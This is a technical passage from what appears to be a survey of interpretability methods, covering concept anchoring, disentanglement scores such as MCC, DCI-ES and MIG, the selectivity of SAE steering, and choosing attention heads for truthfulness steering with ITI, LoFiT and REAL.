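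Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. *Suppression* subtracts the component along $v$ while the network runs, and can be switched off again. *Weight ablation* permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from red's dimension. The table shows how much the reconstruction error rose:

| Color | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: ablation | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: ablation |
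|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, gray, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The errors for red are close to those expected if the network had lost the concept. Reconstructing red as medium gray gives an error of 0.25, and reconstructing it as a random color gives 0.33 on average.

With the anchor alone, ablation also destroyed cyan. The anchor loss pulls red to one end of the axis but does not constrain the other end, and cyan, the opposite of red, evidently ended up there. Suppression left cyan intact, which suggests that it acted only on the positive side of the axis, although the formula in the paper would also remove a negative component.

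Fraser and Wielopolski added two repulsion terms, $\max(0, \hat z \cdot v)$ and $\hat z_1^2$, to reserve the whole dimension. The terms push every example away from the axis and need no labels. They are strong early in training, to clear the dimension, and weaken later so that the anchor can move red into it. With these terms, ablating the dimension left cyan intact.

The table shows results for the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs. Selectivity is the $R^2$ between a color's error and a power of its similarity to red, so 1 means that the error depends only on the color's similarity to red. For ablation with repulsion, the chosen model scored 0.98, but the average was 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Developers can therefore expect to train several models and discard some.

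Only the length of $\hat z$ is fixed by construction. The position of red depends entirely on the losses, and none of them penalises a second copy of red in another dimension. The autoencoder had little room for a copy, since everything has to pass through five numbers, and the high error for red suggests that no useful copy existed. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post that summarises the work, presents the lack of a penalty on representing red as an advantage, because training then does not push the network to disguise the concept.

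A transformer has more space to represent a concept and more paths for information about it. After red is suppressed at one token, a later attention head can still attend to the word "red" in the prompt. The post lists this as an open question, along with possible bypasses through the residual stream. Fraser and Wielopolski had also not yet tested many anchors at once, reserved subspaces for concepts of unknown shape, or how many labels an abstract concept such as deception would need. The value of ⅓ derived from the geometry is the expected damage to red itself, and the evidence that other colors survive ablation comes from measurement, although the post describes the side effects as "bounded analytically from geometry".

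### Who can use these methods

All three methods, like finetuning with codebooks, require control of training, preferably from the start. Madsen and colleagues say their approach also applies to finetuning, but with weaker guarantees.

The Dual-Stream Transformer needs no labels, and its prototypes ran on a single consumer graphics card, but every prediction gets somewhat worse, and a person still has to work out which head or stream carries a given factor. Concept modules, by contrast, need a labelled corpus. For Steerling-8B, this meant labelling more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts, and pretraining then took 320 A100 processors about 21 days. A company that trains its own models can do this, but most research groups can't. They can use the released Steerling models instead, as long as the factor they care about is in the models' list of concepts.

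Anchoring needs the fewest labels and would be the easiest to add to an existing training recipe. It caused no visible loss of accuracy in the autoencoders, but they needed a lot of training for such a simple task. It best suits developers who know before training which concept they may later want to remove. For now, it would be better to try it on a small transformer than in an expensive training run, because the color experiments can't show whether attention would bring the concept back.

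## Measuring whether factors are separate

A feature, block or code that seems to represent one factor may also encode others. RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores and the Gini score for neighbor distance minimization test for this by changing a hidden state and running the rest of the model from there. Another group of scores takes less compute and requires only the features and labelled examples. Researchers who trained networks to recover known factors, often from images or simulated data, developed these scores before SAEs became popular, and some researchers now also use them to evaluate SAEs.

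### The best-matching feature

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) finds the single feature that tracks each factor best and averages the correlations. Mueller and colleagues define it this way in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, for factors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and features $f_i$:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_{\text{test}}\big(f_{i(j)},\, z_j\big), \qquad i(j) = \arg\max_i \big|\rho_{\text{train}}(f_i, z_j)\big|.$$

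Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. A score of 1 means every factor has a feature that equals it up to scale and an added constant.

MCC is misleading when the factors are correlated. Suppose a feature adds French and maleness in equal parts, and the two vary equally. If they are independent, the feature's correlation with each is 0.71. If their correlation is 0.9, the feature's correlation with each is 0.97, so it looks almost like a clean feature for either. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that MCC approaches 1 for a linear mixture of the factors as the correlation between them approaches 1. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring on test sentences in which the factors are uncorrelated.

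With many features and few examples, some feature will also match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for features of pure noise in a test with half as many features as examples, though a chance score that high requires very few examples. They estimate that the chance level for $m$ features and $n$ examples grows like $\sqrt{2\ln m / n}$. For 4,096 features, that is about 0.41 with 100 examples and 0.13 with 1,000. They recommend reporting the score of random features next to the real score. Choosing the feature on one set of examples and scoring it on another, as in the formula above, removes most of this bias.

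Some versions of MCC pair each factor with a different feature and average only over the pairs they can make, so missing factors don't lower the score. In one test, a representation that kept only one of ten factors still scored 1.0.

### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

MCC gives no reason for a low score. The factor might be missing, spread over many features, or mixed with another factor. *DCI-ES*, by Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), uses separate scores for these cases. (The S stands for size, the number of factors divided by the number of features.)

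The calculation starts with a classifier that predicts the factors from the features. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of feature $i$ for predicting factor $j$, scaled so that the importances for each factor sum to 1. For $K$ factors and $L$ features,

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$ rescales the importances of one feature to sum to 1.

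*Disentanglement*, $D_i$, is 1 if feature $i$ matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Suppose a feature's importances for four factors are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large share contributes $-0.97\log_4 0.97 = 0.021$ to the entropy and each small one contributes 0.033, for a total of 0.12, so $D_i$ is about $1 - 0.12 = 0.88$. A feature split evenly between two of the four factors gets 0.5. The overall $D$ weights each feature by its share of the total importance, so features that the classifier doesn't use don't count.

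*Completeness*, $C_j$, is 1 if a single feature is enough for factor $j$. If the factor is spread evenly over 10 of 1,000 features, the entropy is $\log_{1000} 10 = \tfrac13$ and $C_j$ is about 0.67, which is fairly high for a factor split across 10 features. The score also rises with the size of the SAE, because the base of the logarithm is the number of features. In an SAE with 16,384 features, a factor spread evenly over 10 of them scores 0.76. Completeness scores are therefore comparable only between featurizers of the same size.

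*Informativeness*, $I_j$, is 1 minus the classifier's prediction error for factor $j$. *Explicitness*, $E_j$, depends on how powerful the classifier has to be. One trains a series of classifiers with capacities from $\kappa_1$ to $\kappa_T$, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plots the loss of each. If $A_j$ is the area between this curve and its lowest point, then

$$E_j = 1 - \frac{A_j}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell_{\text{base}}-\ell_{\text{best}})},$$

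where $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of a trivial guess and $\ell_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest possible loss. With capacities 1 to 5, a loss that falls steadily from 1 to 0 gives an $E_j$ of 0. If the loss is already 0.2 at the lowest capacity, 0.1 at the next and 0 from then on, $E_j$ is 0.9.

High $I$ and $E$ mean little more than that the factors are readable. A linear mixture in which every feature contains equal amounts of every factor can have perfect $I$ and $E$ with a $D$ of 0. Each feature equals one factor, up to its sign, only when all four scores are 1, there are as many features as factors, and the classifier is linear.

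Large representations also have an advantage on some of these scores. On images with seven known factors, Eastwood and colleagues found that $E$ rose from 0.71 for an autoencoder with 7 dimensions to 0.90 for one with 100. For a linear mixture of the factors, Joshi and colleagues found that $D$ rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were still mixed. An SAE with thousands of features and a handful of labelled factors has far more features per factor, so its $D$ should be compared with that of a random featurizer of the same width.

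### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap (MIG), from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), needs no classifier. For each factor, one takes the two features that reveal most about it and measures how far the better one is ahead:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(f_{\text{1st}};\, z_k) - I(f_{\text{2nd}};\, z_k)}{H(z_k)}.$$

$I$ now stands for mutual information, and dividing by the factor's entropy $H(z_k)$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. To estimate these quantities for continuous features, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sorts each feature's values into 20 bins, using 10,000 examples.

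MIG measures whether a factor is concentrated in one feature, as completeness does, but it doesn't reliably measure whether that feature is free of other factors. If two features both represent tense perfectly, the gap for tense is zero, even if neither feature contains anything else. If one feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four combinations of language and tense, and all the other features are noise, MIG is 1, even though a single feature represents both factors.

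In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a MIG of 0.173 for SAE features trained on labels, compared with 0.000 for a standard SAE with the same architecture. They finetuned GPT-2 on the biographies of 1,000 invented people, froze it, and trained the SAE on its hidden states. The SAE has 10,000 ordinary features and six reserved slots, one for each relation that can be asked about, such as a person's employer or birth date. Additional losses train each slot on labels.

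This gain shows that each relation has a slot that is more informative about it than any other slot. Since the training losses rewarded this, the score is mainly a check that the training worked. The standard SAE's score of zero is weak evidence of entanglement, because an SAE that cleanly splits each relation across several similar features would also score close to zero.

How good a MIG of 0.173 is in absolute terms depends on how the score is normalised. Suppose each slot switched on for exactly one of six equally common relations. MIG would be 0.93 if $H(z_k)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no label for the relation, but 0.23 if it is the entropy of the choice among all six.

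The more important question is whether a slot that identifies a relation also controls it. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding the vector of a different slot to the hidden state. For example, after a question about someone's birth date, adding the vector for "university" should make the model name that person's university. They also retrained the SAE without each of its additional losses. Here the middle column gives the share of questions, in unfamiliar wording, for which the right slot was the strongest:

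| Version | Right slot strongest | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91% | 85% |
| Without the loss that ties slots to labels | 17% | 5% |
| Without the loss that decorrelates slots from other features | 69% | 5% |
| Without the loss that predicts the answer from the slot | 17% | 72% |

With six slots, guessing would be right 17% of the time. The last two rows show that success at identifying the relation doesn't guarantee success at changing the answer, or the reverse. Without the decorrelation loss, the slots usually identified the relation but could not change the answer, probably because the ordinary features also carried the relation. Without the answer loss, the slots were useless for identifying relations. Adding their vectors still changed the answer in 72% of cases, but only at 50 times the strength the full version needed.

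The gap between how well the slots separate factors and how often swaps succeed is even clearer on two-step questions, such as "Who is the friend of the mentor of Barbara?" The right slot was the strongest in every case, and MIG was about nine times that of a standard SAE (0.035 against 0.004), but only 7.9% of swaps succeeded. Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the model's use of attention, since the answer to a two-step question depends on information from many earlier tokens and the swap changes only one.

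### Sentences with four known factors

AlignSAE's swaps test whether the target changes. Mueller and colleagues also measured the effects on other factors and compared the results with the correlational scores for the same features.

They generated sentences from a grammar that assigns each one a value for four factors:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
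- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The dataset had 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. To test whether correlated factors are harder to separate, one pair of values, usually science and positive sentiment, was made to occur together more often in the training data, with correlations ranging from 0 to 1.

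Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on the hidden states of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, keeping both models' weights frozen. These included the standard ReLU design and Top-K SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. They also trained sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which take as input the difference between the hidden states of two sentences, so that their features should represent what changed. For comparison, they used public SAEs trained on ordinary text, randomly initialised SAEs, the raw hidden state, and linear probes trained on the labels.

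Probes had the highest MCC by a wide margin until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs did best among the methods without labels, and the SSAEs' score hardly changed even at a correlation of 1. The public SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the synthetic sentences, so someone looking for a common factor may not need to train an SAE on a special dataset.

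Still, MCC was well below 1 for all the SAEs because each factor was spread over many features, even though each useful feature mostly belonged to one factor. This shows in the DCI-ES scores, where completeness was low but disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high. Mueller and colleagues checked this with probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most SAEs, the probes improved little beyond about ten features, but for ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

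Width alone probably doesn't explain the high $D$, because the raw hidden state also has far more dimensions than there are factors, and its scores were not as consistently high as those of the SAEs. By these measures, the SAEs had separated the factors. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, and any failures to come from features too weak to change their own factor.

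### Independence and selectivity

To test this, they found the feature most correlated with each of the 11 values, such as "past" or "science", and steered it to five times its maximum in the training data. A probe on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of all 11 values changed.

Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$. The two scores are

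$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \notin G(i)} |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \notin G(i)} |S_{ji}|}.$$

$G(i)$ contains all values of the factor that $i$ belongs to. If $i$ is "news", the sums skip all four domains, since making a text more like news should make it less like fantasy. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own value with its effects on other factors. Independence compares the feature's effect on its own value with the effects that other factors' features have on that value.

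A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are only two features, one for French and one for maleness, with these effects:

| | Change in French | Change in maleness |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the French feature | 4 | 1 |
| Steer the maleness feature | 3 | 4 |

The French feature has a selectivity of 4/1 = 4, but French has an independence of only 4/3, because the maleness feature also moves it.

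Neither score has an upper limit, because the denominators leave out the steered factor. A selectivity of 0.84 means that the unintended changes added up to about 1.2 times the intended one, not that 84% of the effect was on target. The scores also depend on how many other values are summed in the denominator. In this study there are seven to nine, so a feature that moved everything equally would score about 0.13 on average. Adding more factors to the test would lower the scores even if the features stayed the same.

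These are the mean scores after training with weakly and strongly correlated data:

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia-70M: independence | selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
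| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering raised the intended values, so the features weren't too weak. But mean selectivity was below 1 in every row, so for a typical feature the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. Where it was 0.29, they totaled more than three times the intended change. The best individual features reached selectivity of up to 1.29 and independence of up to 1.67, so some values could be steered fairly cleanly.

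The ReLU SAEs were a weak example of their kind. In Pythia, about 45% of their features were active at once, compared with 2.4% for Top-K, and features that are active nearly everywhere are unlikely to be selective. But this can't fully explain their low selectivity, because the SSAEs had the same selectivity of 0.29 with only about 1% of their features active in Pythia.

Correlated training data had no consistent effect on steering. In Pythia, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the selectivity of Top-K SAEs and raised that of SSAEs. In Gemma, it raised the selectivity of Top-K SAEs. The generated examples suggest that a complete correlation matters. When Gemma was steered towards science after the opening "Once upon a time", it wrote about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on data in which science text was always positive, it wrote about a girl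 with a heart condition who was also "brave".

### Why additive effects need not be selective

One possible reason for the side effects is that features interact, so that steering one changes how the model responds to others. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately and then together. They call the features disjoint if the effects simply add up:

$$\Delta_i(\text{both}) = \Delta_i(\text{feature } i) + \Delta_i(\text{feature } j),$$

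where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-odds of value $i$. Over a range of strengths, the $R^2$ between the predicted and the actual changes was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE and both models. Interactions therefore don't explain the side effects.

Two features can have additive effects without being separate. In the example of French and maleness, if the effects add up, steering both features changes French by 4 + 3 = 7 and maleness by 1 + 4 = 5. Neither feature is selective, because steering either one changes both French and maleness.

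The same is true in general for small changes. If $w_B$ is the direction in which the rest of the model reads factor B, adding two steering vectors changes the score of B by

$$w_B^\top(v_1 + v_2) = w_B^\top v_1 + w_B^\top v_2.$$

This holds for any two vectors. Selectivity requires $w_B^\top v_1$ to be zero, but additivity does not. Two copies of the same feature would also pass the additivity test, since steering both would have twice the effect of steering one. A high $R^2$ is therefore evidence that the model responds almost linearly, but it doesn't support Mueller and colleagues' interpretation that the two features occupy different subspaces.

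For the SSAEs, additive effects are almost mathematically guaranteed. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the last layer, where they also applied the linear probe, so there is almost nothing in between that could produce an interaction. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, which act on a middle layer, because their effects still added up after several more layers of attention and MLPs.

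Additivity makes it possible to predict the side effects of steering several features at once from tests of each one alone. It also makes those side effects easier to cancel. In the example, adding four units of the French feature and subtracting one unit of the maleness feature would change French by 13 and leave maleness unchanged.

### Features that detect and features that control

Another possible reason is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features. They chose the features that correlated most with a factor in the input, but these may not be the ones that affect it in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes *input features*, which respond to certain tokens, from *output features*, which make the model produce certain tokens.

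They start by multiplying a feature's decoder vector, after normalization, by the model's output word vectors. This gives a rough list of the tokens that the feature promotes, an approach known as the logit lens. Let $\ell$ be the top 20 tokens on that list, and let $T$ be the tokens in real text on which the feature is most active. The input score is the overlap between the two:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

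For the output score, they strongly activate the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the token $\ell^*$ from the list that ranks highest in the model's prediction. With $p$ as its probability, $r$ as its rank and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary,

$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big[\Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p\Big]_{\text{steered}} - \Big[\Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p\Big]_{\text{original}}.$$

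In Gemma-2-2B, one feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues measured both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Only a few features scored high on both. Input features were common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Most of the SAEs in Mueller and colleagues' study were trained on a middle layer, so even a very good detector from those SAEs could have been a poor choice for steering.

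Choosing features by output score clearly improves steering. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, combines ratings of whether the text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, AxBench reported scores of 0.19 and 0.14 for SAE features at layers 20 and 31. Arad and colleagues got 0.55 and 0.47 by keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1, and they describe the gain as two- to threefold. But their own runs without the filter scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter itself improved the scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose features fail the threshold, while the published scores for other methods cover all the concepts.

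Mueller and colleagues tested whether this distinction explains their results. They reselected features by how strongly each one affected the last-layer probe, estimating this as the feature's activation times the gradient of the probe's output. The intended effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. The difference between detecting and controlling may therefore explain why a well-correlated feature has little effect. It doesn't explain the side effects, since features chosen for their influence had them too. The output score doesn't account for side effects either, because it measures only whether a feature promotes its own tokens.

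Low completeness is also a problem when steering a single feature, because the rest of the factor stays unchanged. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked SAE features by statistics such as the difference in mean activation between two sets of texts, and steered with the top 100 to 1,500. As they added more features, the success rate rose at first, then levelled off or fell. When they replaced half of the top 100 with random features from slightly further down the ranking, some of the resulting sets worked better than the original. They propose adding features whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as that of a top-ranked feature, since these are likely to be parts of the same concept. This raised the success rate in nearly all their tests, but usually by less than three percentage points.

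### What separation statistics can predict

Scores computed without intervening can still be good predictors of whether steering will move its target. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested this for mean-difference steering, on six models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

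$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\mu$ is the steering vector, and $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariances of the hidden states with and without the behavior. The ratio is large if the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which they define as how quickly the model's preference for the target answer grows with the strength of steering. The relationship held after they controlled for the layer and the dataset.

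Bhattarai and Alhanai also built synthetic hidden states from overlapping features, so that the target's true direction was known. SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched this direction, but at only −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. Overlap causes side effects under superposition. A high SNR is therefore a good sign that the vector points at the target, but it doesn't show what else lies in that direction. They did not measure side effects, and note that better separation might come with worse fluency or worse performance on other tasks.

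### An order for the tests

Since the cheap scores can rule a featurizer out but can't establish that it is selective, it makes sense to run them first and spend more effort on the featurizers that pass:

1. Build a test set in which the factors are uncorrelated, and train a probe for each one. Each probe should be accurate on its own factor and no better than chance on the others. If no probe can read a factor, there is little point in looking for its feature.
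2. Compute disentanglement and completeness for the featurizer, for random features of the same number, and for the raw hidden state. If completeness is low, plan to change groups of features instead of single ones.
3. Set the features for one factor to zero in saved hidden states, and check which probes get worse.
4. Steer each factor while the model runs, at several strengths, and measure the change in every factor. Compare methods at strengths that move the target equally far.
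5. If the plan is to steer several factors at once, test pairs for additivity.
6. Let the model answer questions or write text, and measure the factors in its output.

The third step takes little compute and falls between measuring correlations and steering the model. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) includes two tests of this kind. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features most relevant to one class and checks that the probe for that class gets worse while the others don't. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong cue, for example one that should predict profession but relies on gender. If removing a few gender features makes it better at predicting profession, those features contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

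Neither test requires running the language model again. Setting features to zero is a stricter test of completeness than steering, because pushing a few features hard may change the output even if the factor is spread over many others, while zeroing them removes the factor only if they include nearly all of it. Among the SAEs in the benchmark, the Matryoshka design did best on both tests but was slightly worse at reconstructing hidden states, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would have ruled it out.

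The numbers from Mueller and colleagues' study don't transfer directly to ordinary text. Their grammar fills sentence templates from word lists, so a single word like "malevolent" can reveal the sentiment. The text varies in only four factors, each with a few fixed values, and has nothing like irony or a gradual change of tone. These conditions should make the factors easier to separate, yet steering had side effects even here. An SAE trained on millions of varied documents may also fail in other ways, and a selectivity of 0.84 on this test doesn't imply similar selectivity in a chatbot.

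Measuring the effects with probes adds uncertainty. Selectivity depends on the vector the model's output step uses to score a factor, but the probe uses a vector fitted to labels, and the two may differ. Mueller and colleagues checked that their last-layer probes performed at chance on unrelated factors, but only on unsteered sentences. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum produces hidden states unlike any the probe was trained on, so the probe's output may indicate a change in sentiment that a reader of the text wouldn't notice. The probes cover only the four labelled factors, so if steering the tense also made the text ruder or less accurate, neither selectivity nor independence would measure that change.

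## Using discrete codes to choose where to steer

Steering also requires choosing which parts of the model to change. Llama 2-7B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads, and adding a vector to all of them may disturb many that are unrelated to the target. In *DEAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing the heads with a segmented codebook. They later renamed the method and published it as *REAL* (2026). The method combines a split hidden space with discrete codes, but uses them only to decide where to steer and how strongly.

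### The methods it builds on

REAL takes its steering vectors from one of two earlier methods. The simpler one is inference-time intervention, or ITI, which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed to make models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones by the head's output at the last token. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output during generation:

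$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction of the mean difference between true and false answers, $\sigma$ is the spread of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The shift is constant, so it can go into the model's bias terms and adds almost no computation.

On LLaMA-7B, ITI raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%. This gain depended on both the choice of heads and the choice of vector. Steering every head gave only 35.4% at the best strength for that setup, and steering along the probe's own direction instead of the mean difference gave 34.8%.

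The other method, *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024), learns both by gradient descent. It first trains a set of scaling factors for each head's output and keeps the heads with the largest factors. It then discards the factors and trains an offset vector for each chosen head.

### From a head's output to a list of codes

REAL trains a separate small autoencoder for every head. In a Llama 2-7B head, the output has 128 entries, and the default settings process it as follows:

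1. An encoder compresses the output $h$ to a vector $z$ of 64 entries.
2. The method cuts $z$ into $U = 8$ segments $z_1, \dots, z_8$ of eight entries each.
3. It replaces each segment with the nearest of $K = 32$ codes and records that code's number, $\kappa_u$. All eight segments share one codebook.
4. A decoder reconstructs the head's output from the eight codes joined end to end, $\hat z$.

The result is a list of eight code numbers, with $32^8$ or about 1.1 trillion possible lists. The training loss is

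$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}}$ is the usual three-part loss of a VQ-VAE. The second term is a supervised contrastive loss, which uses the labels to pull answers of the same kind together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = -\frac1N\sum_i \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{P}(i)} \log\frac{\exp(\hat z_i^\top \hat z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(\hat z_i^\top \hat z_k/\tau)}.$$

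The set $\mathcal{P}(i)$ contains the other examples with the same label as example $i$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose a batch has two true answers and one false one. If the true answers have a scaled similarity of 2 to each other and 0 to the false one, the loss for either true answer is $-\log\big(e^2/(e^2+1)\big) = 0.13$. If all the similarities are 2, the loss rises to 0.69.

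### From codes to a score for each head

A head is useful to REAL if its codes distinguish desired answers from undesired ones. To measure this, the method fits a GRU, a small recurrent network, to the code lists of the desired answers. It predicts each code from the ones before it, so the probability of a whole list is

$$p_+(\kappa) = \prod_{u=1}^{U} p_+(\kappa_u \mid \kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_{u-1}).$$

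*DEAL* scored answers by this probability alone. REAL fits a second model, $p_-$, to the undesired answers and uses the ratio $p_+/p_-$. An invented example with six answers shows why this helps (probabilities are per million):

| Answer | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 1 | 20 | 4 | 5.0 |
| True 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| True 3 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| False 1 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| False 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
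| False 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The head's score is its AUC, which here is the share of the nine true–false pairs in which the true answer ranks higher. Ranking by the ratio puts the first two true answers above all three false ones and the third above two, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Ranking by $p_+$ alone gives an AUC of only 5/9, or 0.56, mostly because the second true answer has an unusual list of codes.

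REAL computes the AUC on held-out examples, keeps the heads with the highest scores, and steers each in proportion to its score $s$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{s}{s_{\max}}\,\epsilon\,v.$$

The weights probably don't change much in practice. If the best head has an AUC of 0.90 and another chosen head has 0.80, the second still gets 89% of the full strength.

The vector $v$ is either ITI's mean difference or LoFiT's tuned offset. Unlike steering with Codebook Features, REAL never swaps a code or decodes an edited one into the model. Choosing heads by their codes therefore doesn't remove other factors from the mean difference. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a selected head's output mixes helpful features with harmful ones.

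The score is also a measure of detection, because computing the AUC doesn't involve changing any head. *DEAL* called the method causal attribution, a phrase missing from the later abstract, but as with SAE features, a head that detects a behavior may not control it. *LayerNavigator*, a method for choosing layers, scores both consistency and how well a layer discriminates.

### Truthfulness

The experiments cover eight Llama and Qwen models and nine datasets. The main test uses TruthfulQA in its multiple-choice form. These are the shares of questions, in percent, for which the model gave a true answer the highest probability (a measure called MC1):

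| Model | No steering | ITI | ITI vectors, REAL heads | LoFiT | LoFiT vectors, REAL heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 | 54.5 | 55.9 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.5 | 32.9 | 39.3 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 35.4 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2-13B-Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 | – | – |
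| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 | – | – |

REAL's heads beat ITI's in every row. Zhan and colleagues report an average relative gain over ITI of 20%, with a maximum of 81.5%. Their table gives higher averages, about 30% for MC1 and 23% for MC2, which measures how much probability goes to the true answers.

However, ITI was worse than no steering in five of the seven models. The 81.5% comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI cut the score from 40.2 to 24.5. REAL's gain over no steering on that model is 10.5%, or about four points. Across all seven models, REAL gained an average of 5.5 points over no steering.

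The ITI baseline here may have been weaker than necessary. Yin and colleagues found that ITI raised Llama 2-7B-Chat from 33.7 to 40.0, which is above the 37.0 that Zhan and colleagues report for REAL with the same kind of vector. The two papers agree closely on the base version of Llama 2-7B. Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on the newer models because their heads share some computations, a design called grouped-query attention. ITI may also have been applied too strongly. When asked about wearing a tin-foil hat, Qwen with ITI declined to comment and then produced unrelated text about being an AI assistant that follows instructions.

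The choice of vector also matters much more than the choice of heads. On Llama 2-7B, replacing ITI's heads with REAL's added 6.4 points, while replacing the mean difference with a tuned vector on REAL's heads added another 20.3. Yin and colleagues reached 46.6 on the same model with tuned vectors on random heads, compared with 39.3 for mean differences on REAL's heads. When the vectors are tuned, REAL's choice of heads adds only about 1.4 points, so it makes sense to tune the vectors first when possible.

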